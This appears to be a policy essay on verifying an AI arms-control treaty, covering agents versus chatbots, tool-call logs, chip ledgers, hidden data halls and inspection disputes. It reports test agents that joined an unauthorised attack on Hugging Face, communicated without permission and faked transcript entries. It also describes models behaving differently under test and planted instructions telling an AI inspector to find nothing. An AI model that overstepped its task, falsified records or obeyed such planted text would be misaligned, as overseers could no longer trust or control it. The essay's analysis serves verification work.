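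That may be too optimistic for a treaty with low limits. The reference site's chips are already an older generation, but they could still be used to break the MIRI draft's limits in 2034. Inspectors would need outside equipment to monitor them, or the state would have to switch them off or destroy them.

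## Telling permitted AI use from prohibited agents

A chip that counts its own arithmetic operations could show that a training run had exceeded a limit, but not that someone had run an agent, because an agent uses the same operations as a chatbot. Agents and chatbots differ in what people ask the model to do and in what other software does with its answers.

INF inspectors measured neutrons, but AI offers no comparable signal, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave, and a civilian model can look the same as a military one. Cankaya thinks the hardest breach to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and argues that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training.

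### Where a treaty could draw the line

A treaty could define agents by their tools and ban any model that can change something outside its own computer. An analyst's assistant that searches stored satellite images would then be legal, unless the archive automatically orders a new picture whenever it has no recent one, in which case a search could redirect a satellite. To apply this definition, inspectors would need a list of every tool and its effects, which would show them the sensors and weapons that the state has connected to the model.

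A limit on unattended operation, such as one hour without human input, would not need such a list. A model that translates intercepted messages overnight without human input would break this rule, although it only produces text. A model that fires a ship's guns at incoming missiles would comply, because each engagement lasts seconds. A state could also split a long operation into one-hour runs, with notes saved from each run for use in the next, so inspectors would have to treat linked runs as one.

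Requiring a person to approve each important action comes closest to the understanding that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in November. But it is hard to decide what counts as approval. If an officer receives 200 proposals to break into enemy computers and approves them all in ten minutes, each gets about three seconds of attention, yet the log would show 200 approvals. Inspectors would have to find out what the officer saw and whether anyone ever rejects a proposal.

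A rule on outside connections would be the easiest to inspect, because inspectors can trace cables without reading any data. Some armed forces may isolate their models anyway. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI on security and privacy grounds and mentions military strategy among its uses. But a model on a command network with no link to the internet could still send orders to drones over that network. The treaty would have to cover every link out of the hall, including one that only lets commanders at another base query the model.

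The most workable definition probably combines these tests. It could prohibit a model from taking more than 20 consecutive actions that affect anything outside a sealed test network, unless a person approves each one. This would permit the overnight translation and a search that redirects one satellite. The ship's guns would probably need a separate rule, and the definition would not solve the problem of the hurried officer.

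### Two jobs on the same server

Suppose one eight-chip server at the reference site runs a model with 70 billion weights. On Monday night it summarises 2,000 intelligence reports, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 300 for each. On Tuesday night the same model breaks into the computers of a foreign port. This takes 2,000 steps, and at each one the model reads 5,000 tokens of notes and results and writes 300 tokens of reasoning and commands. Both jobs last nine hours, and each requires

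2,000 × 5,300 × 2 × (7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

The whole hall could do that much computation in about 0.4 seconds. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold for training is almost 7,000 times higher, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop most ordinary work.

| Evidence | Summarising service | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power data | Ordinary inference | Ordinary inference, with pauses while commands run |
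| Token counts | 10 million read, 600,000 written | The same |
| Tool-call log | 2,000 documents fetched | 2,000 commands, such as scans and login attempts |
| Network traffic | Reports come in and summaries go out | Results come in and commands go out, which looks similar if encrypted |
| Model hash | Matches the approved model | Matches the approved model |

The timing of requests can hint at whether a server is running an agent. A server can summarise many reports at once, but an agent has to wait for the result of one step before choosing the next. The state could hide these pauses by having the server handle other users' requests during them, which would also fill the gaps in the power data.

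Only the tool-call log clearly distinguishes the two jobs, and it may not be in the hall. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* explains that an agent's model usually runs on a different machine from the one that executes its commands. For example, the model might run in a data center while the commands execute on a laptop. At the reference site, the software that attacks the port could run at another base, where the inspectors have no access.

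The model still has to write the commands, so a network tap at the hall would capture them. But the state could disguise them by instructing the model to write what looks like a summary, which software at the other base would translate into commands. Re-execution would not expose this, because the declared model did produce that text. To detect the disguise, an inspector would have to understand what the text was for.

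### Lists of approved models and software

A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its prompts and tools. One rule Cankaya thinks rival states might agree on would require approval of every model and scaffold before use, even inside the organisation that built them. Approval might depend on a standard set of tests.

Once the list exists, checking systems against it reveals little, because the inspectors or their computers compare hashes and nobody has to read a prompt. Adding a system to the list is more intrusive. Engineers working for the inspectors would want to read the scaffold's code, which names the tools, and to test the model, perhaps inside the audit room. Tests also have limits, because a model may behave differently during testing. Help Net Security compares this danger to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

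The list would work best if it paired each model with a narrow scaffold. The summarising service only needs to fetch a document and return text, and inspectors could confirm that its code can do nothing else. Approving a general-purpose scaffold that accepts any prompt and any tool would achieve very little. But with narrow scaffolds, a military would need a new approval for each new task, and inspectors would learn something about its plans from every application.

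### Records of tool calls

The state could route all tool calls through one program that records each command, its result and the officer who approved it, then commit to the record with a hash. To check a sample of the record, the computers in the audit room would have to read the commands in full, including the names of targets and databases. Inspectors might prefer to see only categories, such as "search" or "send", but the state would assign the categories, so a computer that the inspectors trust would still have to compare them with the commands.

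Finding one operation this way takes many checks. If the hall handled 10 million requests on the day of the attack, the agent's 2,000 steps would make up 0.02 percent of them. Inspectors would need about 15,000 random checks for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those steps. That is about four times as many checks as they would need in a whole year to find hidden training at the MIRI draft's lower ceiling.

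It may also be hard to tell from a single sampled step whether the AI use was permitted. A command to list the files in a folder could come from an attack or from routine maintenance. To find out, the audit room would have to retrieve the steps before and after it, and so read far more secret material than the sample itself.

### One-way links and inference-only halls

An agent that acts on the outside world needs to send commands and receive the results, and a one-way link can break this loop. If data can only enter the hall, analysts in the building can still read summaries on their screens, but the model cannot send commands out. Inspectors would check the cables and the link's optical parts without having to read any secret content.

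However, commanders elsewhere could not receive answers electronically. A second one-way link, carrying answers out, would solve that problem but would also complete the agent's loop again. The two sides could slow the loop by releasing answers only once an hour. At one step an hour, the attack on the port would take 83 days instead of nine hours. But the model could write a program that, once outside the hall, carried out hundreds of steps without the model, and many commanders could not wait an hour for an answer. Restricting the links also would not stop an agent from working entirely inside the hall, for example to develop an attack that staff then took out of the hall on a drive.

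*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes data centres designed only to run trained models. They would have one-way links, strict internal partitions, fixed software and few outside connections. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. They are meant to stop the most capable states from stealing or tampering with models, not to verify a treaty. RAND considers existing technology good enough to build them, but detailed design and prototyping have yet to be done.

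A defence ministry might want an inference-only building with fixed software for its own protection, which makes it a better starting point than equipment the ministry would accept only because a treaty required it. Fixed software would also make a list of approved systems easier to enforce. Inspectors' engineers would have to study the building's layout and the design of its links, but they would not need to see its prompts. The state might still refuse, because those plans would show a rival which defences it had to defeat to steal the model. An inference-only building can still run agents, so the fixed software and the links would have to prevent that.

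### Automated screening inside the audit room

Software could judge the purpose of the work so that no foreign official has to read it. Cankaya suggests inspector agents, AI models that read recorded work and report whether it broke the rules. One published design lets an AI auditor read private files and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In another demonstration, an AI inspector used data such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference, a much easier task than recognising a disguised cyber operation.

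The audit room's computers, including the inspectors' own, would have to read complete prompts, answers and tool calls. But the state controls much of the text the AI inspector reads, and could hide instructions in it telling the AI inspector to find nothing wrong.

Judgements about purpose also fit poorly with a room that releases a verdict only when all three systems produce the same one. The systems can compute identical hashes, but three different AI models may well give different answers about whether a file search was reconnaissance. Even if their answers matched and wrongly flagged only one request in a thousand, 15,000 daily checks would produce 15 false alarms a day. Someone would have to resolve each one, probably by reading the material.

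Inspectors could screen old records again as better software became available, so a state planning to cheat would have to disguise its work well enough to evade detection by future programs.

### What outsiders learned from one company's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much outside reviewers can learn from agents' records. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

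The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. They could trace how one agent gave assignments to others, and they found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The reviewers could not have learned any of this from power data or token counts.

To test whether their transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Treaty inspectors could use the same method to compare a state's tool-call records with the traffic from a network tap.

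Verification would need a second source of evidence, because agents can falsify records even when their owner is honest. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although METR found only small tests of the technique. The records should therefore come from equipment that the agents cannot access.

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These AI readers made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The readers ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. An AI inspector in an audit room could have the same weaknesses, and fewer people would be able to check its work.

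OpenAI set the dates the review covered, agreed to its seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR thinks a full investigation, including the behaviour's causes in training, could take weeks or months.

A classified site would have much stronger reasons to refuse this kind of access. A transcript of the attack on the port would reveal the target and the security flaw that let the agent in. If the inspectors came from the country that owned the port, they would know what to repair. The agent's reasoning might also include information from a spy. OpenAI could control what its reviewers published, but a state cannot control what a rival's inspectors tell their own government. If the state blacked out passages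 first, the inspectors could not tell whether it was protecting a source or hiding a violation of the limits.

### Weapons that move

Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort could make rules for data center computing verifiable. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. They attribute this to technical limits and political sensitivity, which are most severe when a treaty tries to regulate in detail how a mobile weapon behaves.

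The reference site has a fixed location, and inspectors can tap the cables that carry its work. A drone carries its own computer and may have to operate without any connection. Its owner will not want a foreign device on board that could reveal its position, and inspectors cannot accompany it into combat.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests inspecting only the parts of a drone needed to check that a person controls its use of force. Inspectors would examine the weapon-release system and trace its commands back to their source. The state could keep the navigation and fuel systems closed. A short program called a checkpoint would sit between the closed systems and the weapon and block any order to fire that did not come from an approved human source. Inspectors would have to read only the code of the checkpoint and the weapon-release system.

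Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way. Inspectors could instead look for AI chips near the weapon, but ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for a small drone. The owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. A hash of the software would reveal the change at the next inspection. It could reveal the change sooner if the drone regularly broadcast a new hash, but few militaries would allow that in a war.

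Even a perfect checkpoint could show only that an order came from the approved ground station. If an agent at the reference site sent orders through that station, the drone would accept them as human commands. Inspectors would also have to check the station and the hall.

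## Undeclared chips and exempt allowances

Seals, sensors and audit rooms only work in buildings that inspectors know about. A defence ministry could avoid them all by training a forbidden model in a hall it had never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to get it caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first as training limits were lowered.

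### Keeping a chip ledger

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers, partly because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could keep a ledger of each state's chips, much as a bank keeps an account. For an imaginary state, it might look like this:

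| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared when the treaty began | 600,000 |
| Made at home since then | + 150,000 |
| Imported | + 300,000 |
| Exported | − 20,000 |
| Destroyed in front of officials | − 30,000 |
| Expected total | 1,000,000 |
| Counted at declared sites | 990,000 |

A 1 percent discrepancy in the ledger amounts to 10,000 chips, enough to fill the whole reference site. The chips could be in a warehouse or a secret hall, or a clerk may have made a typing error.

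A broken chip stays on the ledger until officials have certified its destruction, as the MIRI draft requires. Otherwise, the state could report working chips as broken and use them to equip a secret reference site. If 5 percent of a million chips broke each year, for example, it could add 10,000 false reports to the 50,000 real ones.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from when they leave the factory until they are destroyed. If 1 percent of listed chips were missing, about 300 checks would probably reveal the problem, but if only 79 in a million were missing, inspectors would need about 38,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting a missing chip. Because the checks cover only listed chips, they cannot find chips that were never listed.

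Suppliers' records provide a second set of figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can start from the gap of about 50,000, though it does not show where the rest of the processors went.

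Ledgers kept under American export controls have large errors. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. That would fill 66 reference sites. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The American agency that polices these exports is short of money. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the agency's yearly enforcement budget.

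A treaty might do better if both governments shared their records. But a military that wanted to buy chips secretly could use the same brokers and front companies that smugglers use now.

### Chips delivered before the treaty

The first line of the ledger may be the least reliable, because many chips have not been traced to an owner or a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. A separate Epoch AI survey of large sites had identified some of the buildings that house chips, but those buildings held only 15 percent of the total.

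Defence agencies may have bought some of these chips through contractors, and the supplier's records would then name only the contractor. A state planning to cheat would leave such chips out of its declaration. An honest state might also miss some, because the managers of a secret programme may not be allowed to disclose their chips to the officials who compile the declaration.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan it describes, reports a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of giant data centers. It calculates that a state training a dangerous military AI on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

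But 1.5 percent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, which could pass the MIRI draft's main ceiling in under two and a half hours. The MIRI draft bans any training run above a fixed size, so a ledger can be far too inaccurate to verify that ban even if it is good enough for the group's question of whether a hidden project could overtake the rest of the world.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check those accounts. Looking for secret facilities is a separate task, because the accounts can be correct for all the declared material even if a state has left other material out.

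A treaty could begin with a grace period in which states could add forgotten chips to their declarations without penalty. During this period, inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' old shipping records. If the treaty also tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, but it would shrink slowly. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, about half of the hidden chips would still work after 13 years.

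### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three based on equipment and three on people. Each layer is meant to check both declared and undeclared computing. Network taps and power sensors cannot detect a hall they are not connected to, so the researchers add chip tracking and locked servers to those two layers.

| Layer | How it could expose or stop an undeclared hall | Weakness against a secret military programme |
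|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse forbidden work | Older chips, and home-made ones without the features, still work |
| Network taps | Added tracking shows that chips have gone missing | Tracking misses chips that nobody recorded |
| Power and other sensors | Added locked servers refuse forbidden work | The state can use servers without locks |
| Whistleblowers | Staff or suppliers report the hall | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
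| Interviews | Answers contradict each other or the records | Inspectors may never meet anyone who knows |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking or intercepted messages reveal the hall | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

The human layers could start soonest because they need no new technology. They are also the only layers likely to find a hall that uses old, unrecorded chips. However, Baker and colleagues designed the whole system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a state could break the MIRI draft's limits with far fewer chips.

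### Building underground

Satellite images can supplement all six layers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that reveal an AI data center: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over several months also show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

The reference site would draw roughly 10 megawatts with all its equipment, which makes it about the smallest hall that satellites can find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data center above that size in a test and missed the four below it. A hall with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

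These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the hall. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions hiding a hall by building it underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. Ten megawatts of heat would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by only about 0.02 °C, far too little to stand out from natural changes.

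Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A state could order the company to keep quiet or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, put the hall inside a power plant. A military base also makes the hall easier to hide, because guards, generators and digging are normal there.

Manufacturers' records are the best defence against a military that secretly buys foreign chips, because the buyer does not control them. If the state makes its own chips, inspectors need access to its factories. Neither method helps much if the chips were already hidden when the treaty began. Finding those would probably take a spy, an intercepted message or a whistleblower.

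Rewards might encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. In one case, three people shared $83 million. Money seems more likely to persuade a chip broker or cooling engineer to come forward than an officer who could face a treason charge.

### Ledger errors and exemptions

A state might ask inspectors to leave a few of its intelligence chips alone. This would create the same gap as an error in the ledger, since in both cases nobody checks what the chips do. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one reference-site chip performs about

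10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year

so the unchecked computation each year is

(missing chips + exempt chips) × 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

About 79 chips are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. A ledger that missed 79 chips in a stock of one million would be off by 0.008 percent, and no existing chip ledger is close to that accurate.

Other proposals set much higher ceilings, which makes them easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that cap total training computation at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

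| Ceiling for a training run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of a stock of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.008 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 793 | 0.08 percent |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,300 | 7.9 percent |

With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a ledger error of 1 percent would be tolerable, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting a data hall large enough to exceed the ceiling within a year. But states could legally train much more capable models.

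If 10,000 chips are already missing, refusing to exempt another 16 adds very little protection. But exempt chips differ politically from hidden ones, because a state can use them openly and plan around them, while anyone who works on hidden chips might expose them. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each kind at half the overall limit.

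### What a small allowance would permit

The MIRI draft already contains a small allowance, because its rules apply only to groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen of the reference site's chips fill two servers. They would take about six months to reach the draft's post-training ceiling and five years to reach its main ceiling.

Two servers could do a lot of intelligence work. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, they could use a model with 70 billion weights to summarise about 75,000 reports a day, each 5,000 tokens long. An agency could use the servers to search intercepted messages or translate documents without showing inspectors any of the material.

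The same servers could also run agents. At that efficiency, they could complete more than 13,000 cyber operations like the imaginary attack on a foreign port each year. An exemption small enough to limit training can still defeat a ban on agents. If a treaty banned agents, even one exempt server would need a one-way link or some other restriction on what left the room.

Pooling exempt chips would quickly weaken the limit on training. Five agencies with 16 exempt chips each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. They might train one model over long-distance links, though this is still difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. But if a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP, such a run would reach 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI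 draft's post-training ceiling. The agencies could also avoid the links by moving their ten servers into one room, where no inspector would see them.

The treaty should therefore cap the whole state's allowance and name the building where the exempt chips must stay. Inspectors could count the servers and seal the room without examining the work done there. The cap should also apply to total computing speed, because otherwise newer chips would increase the computing power it allows every year.

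### How quickly a safe allowance shrinks

As algorithms improve, the allowance would have to shrink to stay safe, just as the treaty's ceilings would have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, which is one of several estimates.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, which works out at about 2.7-fold a year. Its own experiments suggest that the gains depend heavily on scale. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year improvement may have been just 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Applied to the 79 chips that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, the three rates give very different results:

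| Yearly improvement | Chips needed for the same ability after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | Less than one |
| 2.7-fold | 4 | Less than one |
| 1.35-fold | 32 | 18 |

The slowest rate is probably too low, because it comes from runs a hundred million times smaller than the MIRI draft's main ceiling. At either of the faster rates, the draft's allowance of 16 chips would be too large within two years, even if only one agency had it.

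Progress may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Another such discovery could make an allowance unsafe very quickly, though the allowance could stay safe for longer than expected if several years pass without one.

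*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding newer models that match older ones while using less training computation. Its data covered too narrow a range of model sizes to show whether progress is slower for small models, which negotiators setting a small allowance would most need to know. They could make the allowance expire every year unless both sides agreed to renew it. That would be safer than a fixed number, but an intelligence agency could not rely on having the chips the following year.

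Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computation or AI ability can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. States could gain more time by restricting chip production, and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms, but both restrictions would be costly.

### Evidence for a challenge request

A government that finds a hidden data hall may not want to reveal how it did so. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) describes a 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they feared would go to China illegally. Citing such a tracker in a challenge request would alert smugglers to search their shipments for others.

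The accusing state could instead use the secret information to look for evidence that it can show. Suppose a tracker reveals that 2,000 chips have gone to an air base. The state asks the treaty body to compare the seller's deliveries with the chip count at the buyer's declared halls, which shows that 2,000 are missing. The state then buys commercial satellite images of the base, which show a new substation and cooling units. Its request cites the missing chips and the images but not the tracker.

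A hall with 2,000 chips is too small for satellites to find reliably, but images are more useful when an analyst already knows where to look. The IAEA, for example, uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. They also mention a private group that used commercial images to show new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

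The choice of site could still reveal the source. If the base had no obvious connection with the missing chips, its commander would start looking for a spy or a tracker. The accusing state could wait until more people knew about the hall, but 2,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The treaty body could better protect the source by routinely comparing every large buyer's deliveries with its inventories, so that a comparison would not look like an accusation.

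A government will often have stronger evidence than it can show. Many bases have new cooling units, and a ledger gap may be a clerical error. Satellite images of a container with 79 chips would probably show nothing unusual, and the ledger gap would be too small to notice. The request would then depend on a human source or an intercepted message, which governments are least willing to reveal.

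## Refusals, espionage and disputed findings

When a government cannot reveal its best evidence, the accused state can more easily refuse an inspection. The refusal proves little, because a state that has followed every rule may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

### Why a compliant state might refuse

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that two rivals would both gain if they agreed on the outcome an arms race would produce and saved the cost of arming. Each fears that the other will cheat in secret. Inspectors with enough access could detect cheating, but on a military base they also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

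Their model is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Two states dispute something worth 100 in total. A war would give the inspecting state 60 and the inspected state 30, and would destroy the other 10. If the inspected state secretly built a new weapon, a war would give it 90 instead of 30. Each attempt to build one costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, so the expected gain from trying is

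0.1 × (90 − 30) − 1 = 5

An agreement saves the 10 that a war would destroy, and the inspecting state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The inspected state loses the reward if the weapon works, because it cannot then stay secret, or if inspectors detect a failed attempt. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

(0.1 + 0.9*d*) × 10 ≥ 5

so a 44 percent chance of detection is enough. Coe and Vaynman show that monitoring never has to be perfect as long as it reveals nothing of military value.

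If an inspection reveals something, the agreement may fail. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 35 to it. The agreement must leave it at least that much, so the inspecting state can have no more than 65. If the inspectors' discoveries made war worth 66 to the inspecting state, no division would satisfy both sides, even though both would be worse off without an agreement.

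According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when the restricted activity looks like permitted work and shares a building with other secrets. AI development in a military computing hall meets both conditions.

Their historical cases broadly support the argument. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, where verifying limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place for intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself.

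The missile talks also show a weakness in the theory. Soviet leaders eventually accepted inspections, largely because they concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Their opinion of how dangerous inspections were had changed more than the bases had, so it is hard to predict from the technology alone whether a state will accept inspections of its data halls.

### What a yes-or-no answer can reveal

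Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state had complied. Engineers propose information barriers and audit rooms for AI that would use machines to do much the same.

Daley, in War on the Rocks (August 2026), doubts that this solves the problem. Software that is better at detecting a forbidden training run is also better at drawing conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine even a narrow report with satellite images and information about hiring and shipments of parts. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had made the general point that new technology can improve espionage as well as monitoring.

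The objection is strongest against detailed logs. A box that gives one yes-or-no answer every six hours can send at most four bits a day, or 1,460 bits a year, which is about 180 characters of text. No future software can extract more than that from the answers themselves. If every answer is "compliant", the answers reveal almost nothing beyond compliance.

That fact can still be useful to a rival. Suppose satellite images show the reference site's cooling units running at full power for a week. The hall could be training a model or supporting a military operation. A "no training" verdict would rule out the first explanation. Delaying the verdicts would have the same drawback as delaying camera recordings.

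Daley is therefore right that a narrow answer can reveal more than it contains, but it reveals much less than raw readings would. Daley would require designs that separate the evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It is "conjecture", in Daley's words, whether engineers can do this against a hostile state.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

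After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. The inspectors had a right to go anywhere, but Iraq obstructed them at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security. In 1996 the two sides agreed on rules for sensitive sites that allowed only a small team to enter at first.

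The dispute then turned to Saddam's palaces. Iraq told UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, that eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings were "absolutely off-limits", according to Inter Press Service. The United States assembled more than 25,000 troops in the Gulf. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a memorandum that opened the eight sites to inspection under special procedures.

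*Letter Dated 9 March 1998 From the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) provided for at least two senior diplomats to accompany each team as observers. UNSCOM and the IAEA would still decide when a visit was necessary, which experts to send and how much notice to give. If an Iraqi official objected to the team entering a particular building, the team had to consider the objection but could then decide for itself whether to enter. The diplomats could report bad conduct but could not stop an inspection.

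Diplomats could check inspectors' conduct in a palace but had little chance of noticing a hidden receiver. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had concealed antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Post described an operation unknown to UNSCOM and unrelated to its task. The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded messages.

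The evidence for the hidden antennas came from unnamed officials and documents. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman admitted that the United States had gathered intelligence but said all of it was meant to help UNSCOM find weapons. Coe and Vaynman also cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Iraq's fear was therefore reasonable, but its refusals made it look guilty. The office that hid its weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that it had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman follow later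 research that found considerable evidence that Saddam feared for his own safety. That research found no evidence for some analysts' view that he had kept up doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran.

Inspectors' equipment at a data hall would create a similar risk of espionage. A network tap handles far more secret material than UNSCOM's equipment did, and even an honest treaty body might not know that a member state's engineers had altered the tap.

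### Who took the samples at Parchin

The dispute in Iran was about who collected the evidence. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal provided close monitoring of civilian plants but none at military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had been asking since early 2012 to visit a building at one of these bases, Parchin, and satellite images had since shown Iran demolishing structures and moving soil there.

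Under a confidential arrangement, Iranian staff took wipe samples at the building themselves in September 2015. Iran said no inspectors were present. The IAEA said it had monitored the work well enough to vouch for the samples, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, visited the building. American critics complained that the agency was letting a suspect investigate itself.

The IAEA reported in December that the samples contained two particles of apparently man-made uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said that its evidence did not support Iran's description of the building as a chemical store, and that Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously weakened the agency's ability to verify. The three-year wait probably damaged the investigation more than the choice of who took the samples.

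At a computing hall, the state's staff would probably insist on retrieving the classified files themselves. This would matter less than it did at Parchin if trusted equipment had already hashed those files.

### An American right to refuse

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president deny a request under the Chemical Weapons Convention to inspect any facility in the United States if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. Congress passed this one-sentence exception in 1998. It does not require the president to persuade a court or offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion. Using it to refuse a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty.

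The same law requires a criminal search warrant if consent to a challenge inspection is withheld. A judge must find probable cause, and the government must provide the accusing state's evidence or reasons. A private company running a classified data hall might therefore be able to demand more evidence than the treaty requires in a request, which would be a problem for an accusing state trying to protect a spy.

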